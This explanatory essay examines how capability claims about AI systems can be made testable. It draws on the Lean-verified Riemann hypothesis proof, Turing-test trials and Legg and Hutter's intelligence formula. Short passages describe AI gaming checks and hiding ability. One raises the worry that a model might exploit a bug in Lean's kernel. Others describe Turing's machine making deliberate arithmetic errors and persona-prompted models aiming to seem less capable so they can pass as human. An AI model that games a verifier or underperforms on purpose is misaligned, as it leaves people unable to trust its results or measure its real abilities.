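# Whether capability claims about AI systems are specified well enough to be tested

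## What must a capability claim state before it can be tested?

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence system can or cannot do a certain kind of thing, such as translate contracts, write working software, reason, or match an expert. Most such claims now concern large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text, computer code or actions in response to requests. Companies make capability claims when they sell these models, critics make them when they deny that a model really understands anything, and legislators write them into laws. Some claims are precise enough for an outsider to check, but many are too vague, and others come with exact figures from tests that measured something other than the claimed capability.

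Psychologists use the word "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, intelligence or reasoning. To measure a construct, researchers operationalise it, which means they replace it with tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, uses the benchmark GSM8K as an example. The construct in GSM8K is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the tasks are grade-school maths word problems with short answers, and the scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the correct one. Under that rule, a model can reason soundly and get no credit because it slipped in the last subtraction, or get full credit for reaching the right number by luck. The score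 shows how often the final answers matched, and any claim about reasoning is an inference from it.

Scores also depend on things outside the model. The harness, which is the software around a model during a test, determines what input the model receives, what it retains between steps, and which tools it may use. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, by rewording the request, adding tools, training the model further, or using more computing power. Two laboratories can run the same model on the same questions and report different scores because one supplied a calculator and allowed fifty tries at each question.

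### What a claim has to fix

A capability claim has an adequate specification when competent people, including people who disagree about AI in general, would agree on which results would confirm it and which would refute it. For that the claim has to fix six things:

1. The system: which model, in which version and which harness. If a person helps, that person is part of the system.
2. The tasks: what kind of work the claim covers, and how the testers picked their examples from all the work of that kind.
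3. The conditions and the budget: what information, tools, human help, time and money the system gets.
4. The measure: what counts as success, and who or what judges it.
5. The standard: a fixed mark to reach, or a comparison group. "Better than experts" needs to name the experts and say what time and tools they had.
6. The reliability: whether the system succeeds once, usually or always, and over how many attempts.

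A testable version of the claim that a model "can do school mathematics" might be that the model on sale on 1 December gives the exact answer to at least 95% of the questions in GSM8K, with no calculator and one attempt at each question. The 95% threshold is arbitrary, and this claim is much narrower than the original, but anyone with access to the model can test it.

### Vague claims and misdirected tests

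Suppose a company announces that its model "reasons like an expert". One doctor gives the model examination questions and finds that it beats most colleagues. Another gives it a week of ordinary hospital paperwork and finds it hopeless. Both may have tested carefully, but neither has confirmed or refuted the claim, because the company never specified the tasks, which expert it meant or the standard of performance. Further testing will not settle their disagreement, which is about what the claim means. Many claims that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system with the full range of human mental abilities) has arrived are underspecified in the same way.

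An exact claim can still lack validity. The AIME is a mathematics contest for American high-school students, who take it without calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that its examiners therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions can be exact, repeatable and honestly reported, and still not predict how the model would do on the same problems with larger numbers, which language models of the time handled badly. The score measures something narrower than whether the model "can solve problems of this kind." This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct that the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists have developed several theories of how to establish it.

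A vague claim needs more detail, while a claim whose test measures something else needs either a better test or a narrower wording. Fixing vagueness can easily lead to the second problem, because the quickest way to make "reasons like an expert" checkable is to tie it to whatever benchmark is at hand, even if that benchmark doesn't measure expert reasoning.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

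On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For a complex number *s* with real part greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to all other complex numbers except *s* = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The location of the zeros helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

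Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check. The result is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

"Checked in Lean" is itself a claim that needs a specification. Eight days before Alpöge's release, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, showed how the phrase can mislead. Its simplest example is a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* does not equal *c*^*n*. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero makes the statement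 false. The code still compiles because it only states the claim, without including a proof.

A larger example is the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in October 2026. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked the main result" would have made the validity mistake, even though the checking itself is close to perfect in this field.

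In the Riemann case, volunteers closed these gaps within a day. The joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports four checks. Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the library's statement and found an exact match. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

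The last check guards against the possibility that an AI system might exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small trusted program that rejects bad proofs, instead of proving the theorem. Some people worried about this in 2026 because, as Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche*, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs, though Breitner had not seen one exploit a bug this way unasked. The checkers that volunteers ran on the Riemann proof included Breitner's own, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

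The proof is correct, and the claim "Alpöge and Claude produced a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis" is about as well specified and well tested as a claim about an AI system can be. Many people concluded from it that AI can now prove such theorems. That broader claim leaves much open, as the six items on the list show.

A capability claim must first identify the system it describes. Claude is a family of models that Anthropic revises every few months, but the passages of Alpöge's announcement reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) don't specify a version. More seriously, the system that succeeded included a mathematician. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, the result "seems to have required the expertise of the human guiding it", unlike other recent results from AI.

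The tasks are unclear too. "Such theorems" could mean famous conjectures in number theory, open problems anywhere in mathematics, or any problem whose answer a computer can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, takes the broadest reading. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. He also notes that the famous problems AI solved earlier may have been the ones that happened to be easy for it, whereas people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the one to watch. That removes the suspicion that the problem was picked after the result. But one theorem is still not a sample, and Williams thinks the ability might extend little beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could settle the hardest conjectures and still struggle to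 plan a wedding.

The best evidence on the conditions is Alpöge's own recollection, again as Mowshowitz quotes it. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified "toy setting", and guided the work to the right full-scale counterpart. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge's one example is the length of a chain of operations, called theta lifts, in the proof. The proof descends from Stepanov's argument for a related problem about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude used the chain to imitate it. Alpöge credits Claude with the startling answer that the chain should have length √*X* for a certain weighted sum over prime powers up to *X*.

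On this account, the human chose the approach and the model supplied decisive steps within it. This is informative, but it is one collaborator's memory, and nobody could turn it into a percentage. The work also drew on other people's results. The timeline in the announcement begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis. The personal blog Grey Enlightenment, in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), noted that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power the work had used, so the claim in the post's title is a guess, though a plausible one.

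A claim that an AI can prove theorems must state its measure, even though Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object to using Lean's verdict as the measure. They hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. The November result had not yet met that standard. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version gave a reason to take it seriously. De Toffoli and Duede can accept every computer check and still deny that Claude "can prove" theorems, because they use the verb for a different achievement. If the claim stated its measure (a formal proof that independent checkers accept, or an argument that number theorists can follow and teach), the two sides would have little to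 dispute about the facts.

If the standard is simply a correct proof, no comparison group is necessary. A claim that AI outdoes mathematicians does need one. Everyone who had attempted the proof since 1859 would be a poor choice, because most of them worked without computers and none had the mathematics of October 2026 to build on. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had a rival draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI according to Williams, but it was still unfinished when Alpöge announced. A fairer comparison would set Alpöge with Claude against equally expert number theorists without it, over the same weeks and with the same papers.

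The public record is thinnest on reliability. In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier run in which it had asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not resolve it but improved a related result, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined. Howlett's *Scientific American* article, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, reported the same failure. "Claude cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis" was a fair summary of that run, but without the date and conditions, the claim was wrong by the end of November. Between the two efforts, the available mathematics had changed, a human expert had started guiding the work, and the model may have changed too, so we cannot tell from the two results which difference mattered.

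They also don't give a success rate, which would require the number of attempts, and only the successes make the news. A single proof would mean a rate of 50% if there were two attempts, but 0.05% if there were two thousand. Repeating the experiment on the same theorem wouldn't help, because the proof is now public and later models may train on it. A test would need a list of other open problems, chosen in advance, and a record of every attempt, the human help and the computing cost.

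### Who acts on capability claims

These details matter because people make decisions based on the short version of a claim. An engineering firm that buys a subscription after reading that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis gets a model without Alpöge's help or Anthropic's computers, and may have no equivalent of Lean to catch mistakes in its own problems. Bean and colleagues observe that benchmarks also steer research by helping to determine which improvements count as useful. They warn that a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the construct it is meant to measure can misdirect research and leave policy without sound evidence.

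Some laws and company policies require extra precautions once a model reaches a described level of ability. If the description is loose, regulators can wrongly require those precautions or wrongly waive them. Suppose a rule applied to any model that "can solve research problems which have defeated experts". An assessor who ran the model alone for an afternoon might find that the rule did not apply. Another who gave the same model six weeks, a large computing budget and a specialist to guide it might find that it did, and they could not tell from the wording which test was right.

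## Did the founders of AI think intelligence could be described exactly?

Words like "solve", "reason" and "think" caused trouble long before regulators had to apply them. In the 1950s the founders of AI tried two ways of dealing with them. Some hoped to describe intelligence so exactly that an engineer could build it from the description. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed leaving "thinking" undefined and setting the machine a test instead. A theorem supported the first approach, but the man who explained it best doubted that it would help with the hardest cases.

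### The Dartmouth conjecture

The field takes its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The proposal suggested that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

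The four proposers had few exact descriptions of intelligence to offer. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated this idea very precisely or worked out examples. They thought creative thinking might be competent thinking with some randomness added, as long as the randomness was guided by intuition, which they did not define. They were confident, however, that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the computers of 1955, though those computers might also be too small and slow.

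The conjecture can be read in two ways. On the demanding reading, someone first works out and writes down what an ability such as using language consists of, and a programmer then turns that description into a machine. On the modest reading, an exact description of the intelligent machine exists in some form, but nobody needs to have written or understood it before the machine works. The phrase "in principle" allows either reading. The proposal's list of topics doesn't settle which was meant, because it includes programming a computer to use language, which suits the demanding reading, as well as networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves, which suit the modest one.

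### Von Neumann's theorem and his doubt

The mathematician John von Neumann had already published the best argument for the conjecture in *General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951). His argument builds on a theorem from *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943).

The theorem concerns networks of very simple artificial neurons. In von Neumann's version, each neuron either fires or stays silent. It has a threshold of one or two, and it fires, after a fixed delay, if at least that many of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs is. If two signals, A and B, both excite a neuron, it fires when A or B is active if its threshold is one, and only when both are active if its threshold is two. If A excites a neuron with a threshold of one and B inhibits it, the neuron computes "A and not B". More complex descriptions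 require only more neurons of the same kind. For example, an engineer can detect that exactly one of the two signals is active by building one neuron for "A and not B" and another for "B and not A", and connecting both to a third with a threshold of one.

Von Neumann concluded that a finite network of this kind can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. So when a critic claims that no machine could ever have some ability, a full description of that ability would serve as a plan for building a machine that has it. Without a full description, the critic hasn't yet said what the machine is unable to do.

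The argument depends on having the description, and von Neumann doubted that people could always produce one. His example was recognising triangles. It is easy to describe how to identify a triangle with straight sides, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the sides, or with only shading and no outline. He suspected that the boundaries of this list would stay indefinite however many cases people added. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. He thought the simplest description of that ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself, and that a description in words would then be longer and less manageable.

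When von Neumann gave the lecture, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the phrase about putting things into words. Von Neumann replied that people might be able to describe the outward functions of the nervous system in ten or twenty years, but that a network designed from their description might be too large to fit in the physical universe. He added that some problems might also be impossible to formulate with the logical techniques of the day.

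### Symbols, skills and names

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had both attended the Dartmouth summer, gave a more definite form to the idea that intelligence could be described exactly. In their lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores patterns, combines them into larger structures, and has processes for creating, copying, changing and destroying those structures. Some structures refer to objects, and others are instructions that the machine can carry out. They hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that analysis would show anything with general intelligence, including a human being, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to be intelligent.

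Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim, comparable to the germ theory of disease. They supported it with programs that solved problems, studies of people solving puzzles, and the absence of a specific rival hypothesis. But it is unclear what would refute the claim. Every program on an ordinary computer manipulates stored patterns, so on a loose reading every program, including a language model, is a physical symbol system, and none could be a counterexample. On a stricter reading, the system must contain symbols that stand for things and rules that operate on them. A language model consists largely of billions of numerical weights, so it looks like the missing rival unless researchers find such symbols inside it. Newell and Simon didn't specify closely enough what would count as finding them.

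The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this approach in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that a chess master sees at a glance which part of the board matters and only then begins to calculate. Beginners may follow rules, but skilled people respond to whole situations, drawing on experience and on having a body. Dreyfus thought a longer rulebook would not help, because each rule requires a judgement about when to apply it, and writing that judgement down produces another rule with the same problem.

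Turing had addressed an early form of this objection in 1950, calling it "the argument from informality of behaviour". He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, for example, but none for when a fault shows both. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People can lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to laws of behaviour, and in that sense be machines.

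Dreyfus accepted that bodies obey physical laws, but he pointed out that planets do too, without calculating their orbits. He argued that such laws don't give a programmer any rules for playing chess or holding a conversation. This was a good objection to the hand-written programs of his time, and it fits von Neumann's worry about triangles. It does not apply to machines in general, because a machine can acquire a skill without anybody writing the rules for it.

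In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott accused his colleagues of naming parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then being taken in by the names. He advised them to call the procedure G0034 instead, and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw. McDermott thought that "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less excitement. A name like "General Problem Solver" is a capability claim with no specification, and because it looks like a label, nobody feels obliged to defend it.

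### Turing's substitution

Turing opened his paper with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. If the meaning of "think" depends on how people commonly use the word, he argued, an opinion poll could settle the question, which is absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's questions by teleprinter. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

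This criterion is a comparison, with the game between the man and the woman as its baseline. The numbers that people usually associate with the Turing test come from a later passage. There, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, stresses that the 70% is part of the prediction, not the criterion. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, report that later writers often treat a figure of about 70% as the pass mark.

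Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He was forecasting public opinion, though he had refused to define thinking by an opinion poll.

The first half of the forecast is unusually specific for a capability claim, with a time limit, a measure and a threshold. But it leaves open who counts as an average interrogator, who the human player should be, and what either of them stands to gain by trying hard, so experimenters have had to decide these things themselves.

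### The modern trials

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the most thorough trial so far. Jones and Bergen first circulated the main results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was the person. Half of the 1,023 games had at most eight messages.

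The programs were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. ELIZA was included to show that the judges could catch a weak program. Some of the language models got only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later experiment, 205 online workers had fifteen minutes for each game. The table shows how often judges took the program for the person; guessing would produce 50%.

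| Program | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person significantly more than half the time. They also could not reliably tell LLaMa with its persona from a person, and tripling the time did not change this.

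The row for ELIZA shows that Turing's 70% means little without a description of the judges. Online workers picked ELIZA over a human in 27% of games, so they identified it correctly in 73%. The 1960s program therefore came within three percentage points of meeting his forecast with the online workers, but missed it by about twelve points with the students.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did no better than ELIZA by the usual statistical standard. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the result, since every program needs some instructions, and a model with none would fail trivially by revealing that it is an AI. That seems right, but then the claim has to include the instructions as part of the system. It is true that GPT-4.5 passes with this persona, but shortening the claim to "GPT-4.5 passes" leaves out something the researchers supplied.

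Rahimov and colleagues argue that easy conditions explain many such passes. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, a human persona. In a two-minute chat with the model alone, 44% of judges recognised it as an AI. That rose to 71% in a five-minute test where judges compared the model side by side with a person, took a quiz on the instructions and could earn a cash bonus for a correct answer. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change helped the judges. Results from such a small model are also weak evidence of how stronger ones would do under the stricter rules. GPT-5 did pass in side-by-side chats three times as long, but its judges weren't paid for correct answers.

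They also object that a machine should never score above 50%. If judges prefer the program to real people, they must be noticing a difference, so the experiment has gone wrong somewhere. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this is a reasonable objection, but reply that people also differ from each other, and most judges may find one person more human than another. On this view, judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk.

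*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) supports that view with a May 2026 trial of ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. The researchers expected judges to identify the model because Finnish is scarce in training data and its everyday spoken form differs markedly from the written one. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Sixteen judges said at some point that colloquial Finnish had revealed which writer was human. They relied on it in 23 exchanges and were right in two, because the model usually wrote the more colloquial answer. The researchers counted any result not significantly different from chance as a pass, which makes a small trial easier to pass than a large one. With 36 judges, they could not rule out that people identify the model correctly about two times in three.

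Judges may also miss evidence that is in front of them. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave more than 3,800 people pairs of short written answers to questions about stories involving such things as irony and deception. One answer in each pair came from a person and the other from a GPT model. When the model was GPT-5, people did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. A simple statistical classifier using features such as punctuation and typing errors separated the two kinds of answer with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself was a far better judge than the human participants. The study used single answers rather than conversations, but it shows that a judge's failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

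The medium matters too. In a spoken version of the test, *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges thought human speakers were human 87% of the time in English, and the best system 38% of the time. Most of the systems tested are now at least a generation old.

### What a pass left open

The specific claim has held up well. Several language models, with suitable instructions, can pass for a person in a short text chat with a stranger. Yet people who disagreed about whether machines think still disagree, and much of the reason is how Turing set up his test.

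Turing proposed his question as a replacement for the original, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he never said that the two meant the same thing. He expected opinions to differ on whether the replacement was suitable. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks, and that we politely assume everyone does. To persuade doubters, he compared questioning the machine about its sonnet to examining a student to find out whether they understand a subject or have learnt it by rote. He expected Jefferson to drop his objection if the machine's answers were good enough. Someone who finds this analogy unconvincing can accept every figure in the table above and still deny that GPT-4.5 thinks.

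The judges seldom held that kind of examination. Jones and Bergen found that they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The reasons judges gave for their verdicts mostly concerned style and the flow of the conversation, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence is now only part of that. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making the mistakes a human would make. He doubts that this is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. In the Finnish trial, ChatGPT wrote its own instructions, which gave its aim as "not to appear intelligent or helpful".

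Turing's imitation game rewarded a machine for hiding abilities that people lack, and he partly foresaw this. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and after thirty seconds gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that a well-programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid giving itself away. This could seem like a detail in 1950, when machines still lacked most other abilities.

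The trials are specified exactly, but their construct validity as tests of thought is doubtful. More judges or longer chats would make the result about imitation more reliable, but would not show how much thinking the imitation requires.

### Building without a description

Turing also saw that nobody would write a good player of the imitation game by hand. He estimated that he could produce about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never threw anything away. He proposed a faster method, which was to program a simple "child machine" and teach it, partly through rewards and punishments. He warned that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

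To make a language model, engineers design a network and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of weights until the outputs come closer to the examples or earn more reward. Nobody writes down how to be sarcastic or how to sound like a shy nineteen-year-old. The model acquires such abilities in training, and its makers often discover them afterwards by trying it out.

The rules that make a hand-written program work can also describe what it should do. Anyone who reads the rules Joseph Weizenbaum wrote for ELIZA can see what the program should do and test whether it does. But the makers of a learned system can describe its network, data and training exactly without mentioning any ability, so anyone who wants to test for an ability has to describe it separately. People who test language models are in much the same position as the psychiatrists Warren McCulloch described in the discussion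 after von Neumann's lecture. McCulloch, co-author of the theorem about networks, envied von Neumann his blueprints. He said psychiatrists faced "an alien, or enemy's, machine", without a plan of it or a clear idea of what it was supposed to do.

Turing gave an early example of how hard it can be to predict a system's behavior from its answers alone. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. A tester who knows a system only by its answers has to assume that untried questions resemble the tried ones, and the answers don't guarantee that.

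For some tasks, it is easy to write a description that is exact enough for checking answers. McCarthy and colleagues called a problem well defined if a machine could test whether a proposed answer was valid, and noted that one could then solve it, very inefficiently, by trying all possible answers in order. Lean can check proofs in this way, so nobody needed a theory of mathematical insight to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026. Engineers can also use a checker's verdicts as rewards when training a system. No such checker exists for good conversation or sound medical judgement.

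Recognising triangles falls somewhere in between. Engineers can train a network on pictures that people have labelled, without compiling von Neumann's endless catalogue, and then test it on more labelled pictures. But where people disagree about whether a shaded blob is a triangle, they will also disagree about the correct label, so the indefinite boundary that troubled von Neumann is now a problem for whoever writes the test. McDermott's warning about names applies to benchmarks as much as to programs.

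The demanding reading of the Dartmouth conjecture has turned out to be wrong about how people would build intelligent machines. Engineers have built systems that use language, form abstractions and prove theorems, three of the things the proposers hoped for, without first describing how anyone does them. This shows that the builders didn't need such descriptions, but not that the descriptions are impossible.

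The modest reading is true of any ability a language model has. The weights and the program that runs them describe the model exactly, and someone with enough paper and patience could compute its replies by hand, rolling dice for any random choices. But LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, and reading them would not tell anyone whether it can reason. Von Neumann suspected that the shortest complete description of the visual brain might be the brain itself. The same may be true of a language model, and a tester could do very little with such a description.

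Neither reading settles whether machines can simulate *every* feature of intelligence, as conjectured. Checking this would require a list of the features or a definition from which to derive them, and McCarthy and colleagues supplied neither.

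## Does a mathematical definition of intelligence make claims testable?

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared dozens of definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then replaced each part of this phrase with mathematics to produce a single equation.

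### The formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent plays a game of guessing how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head can expect a total of 1/2, and one that always guesses two heads can expect 1/4. If both coins always landed tails, those two agents would earn nothing, but an agent that switched to guessing no heads after the first round would earn 1/2.

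The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
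- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a three-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a ten-bit one 1/1024.
- Σ means that the results for all environments are added up, and Υ is the total.

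There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

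Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that remembers which action was rewarded after each observation scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment in E, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and picks the action with the best expected reward. Because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, Legg and Hutter thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

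### Why nobody can compute the score

Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. K is therefore uncomputable, and so is Υ. Even if K were known, a tester would have to run a system in infinitely many environments, each of which can go on forever.

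A claim that some model has a universal intelligence of 0.4 would be precise, but no experiment could confirm it exactly. Mathematicians can still prove things about exactly defined agents, such as AIXI. For any other system, testers have to estimate the score from a finite sample and then show that the estimate tracks the original quantity.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity is fairly robust to this, because switching languages adds at most the length of a program that translates between them. But the formula turns bits into powers of two, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

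Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. Suppose agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in one list environment and 0.3 in one rule environment, while agent B can expect 0.4 and 0.8. They do equally well everywhere else, so only these two environments can affect which agent ranks higher. On the Lisp-like machine, the list environment takes 2 bits to describe and the rule environment takes 4. On the Prolog-like machine, these lengths are reversed.

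| Reference machine | Weight of list environment | Weight of rule environment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List machine | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.244 | 0.150 |
| Rule machine | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.131 | 0.225 |

For example, agent A's score on the list machine is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1/16. Whether A or B is more intelligent depends on the machine, even though neither agent's behaviour changes and the programs differ in length by only two bits.

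Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be as large as anyone likes. They used a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less and every score lies between 0 and 1. In one of their environments, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever again. They gave this environment 99.9% of the weight and shared the rest among all the others. Any agent then scores above 0.999 if it happens to start with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't.

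The weighting satisfies the definition because every environment keeps some weight, even though it looks like cheating. Leike and Hutter could push AIXI's score as close to zero as they wanted by choosing which action leads to hell. With a related construction, they could bring the score of any computable agent, including one that does nothing, as close to the maximum as they wanted. They concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

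Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine could change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be small for capable agents, as long as people chose simple machines. The 2015 proofs don't refute this, since they rely on machines that Leike and Hutter call unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine, though someone still has to choose the standard. Even a small change can also introduce a large bias, since making the programs for all the ordinary environments about ten bits longer, slightly more than one typed character, cuts their weight to a thousandth.

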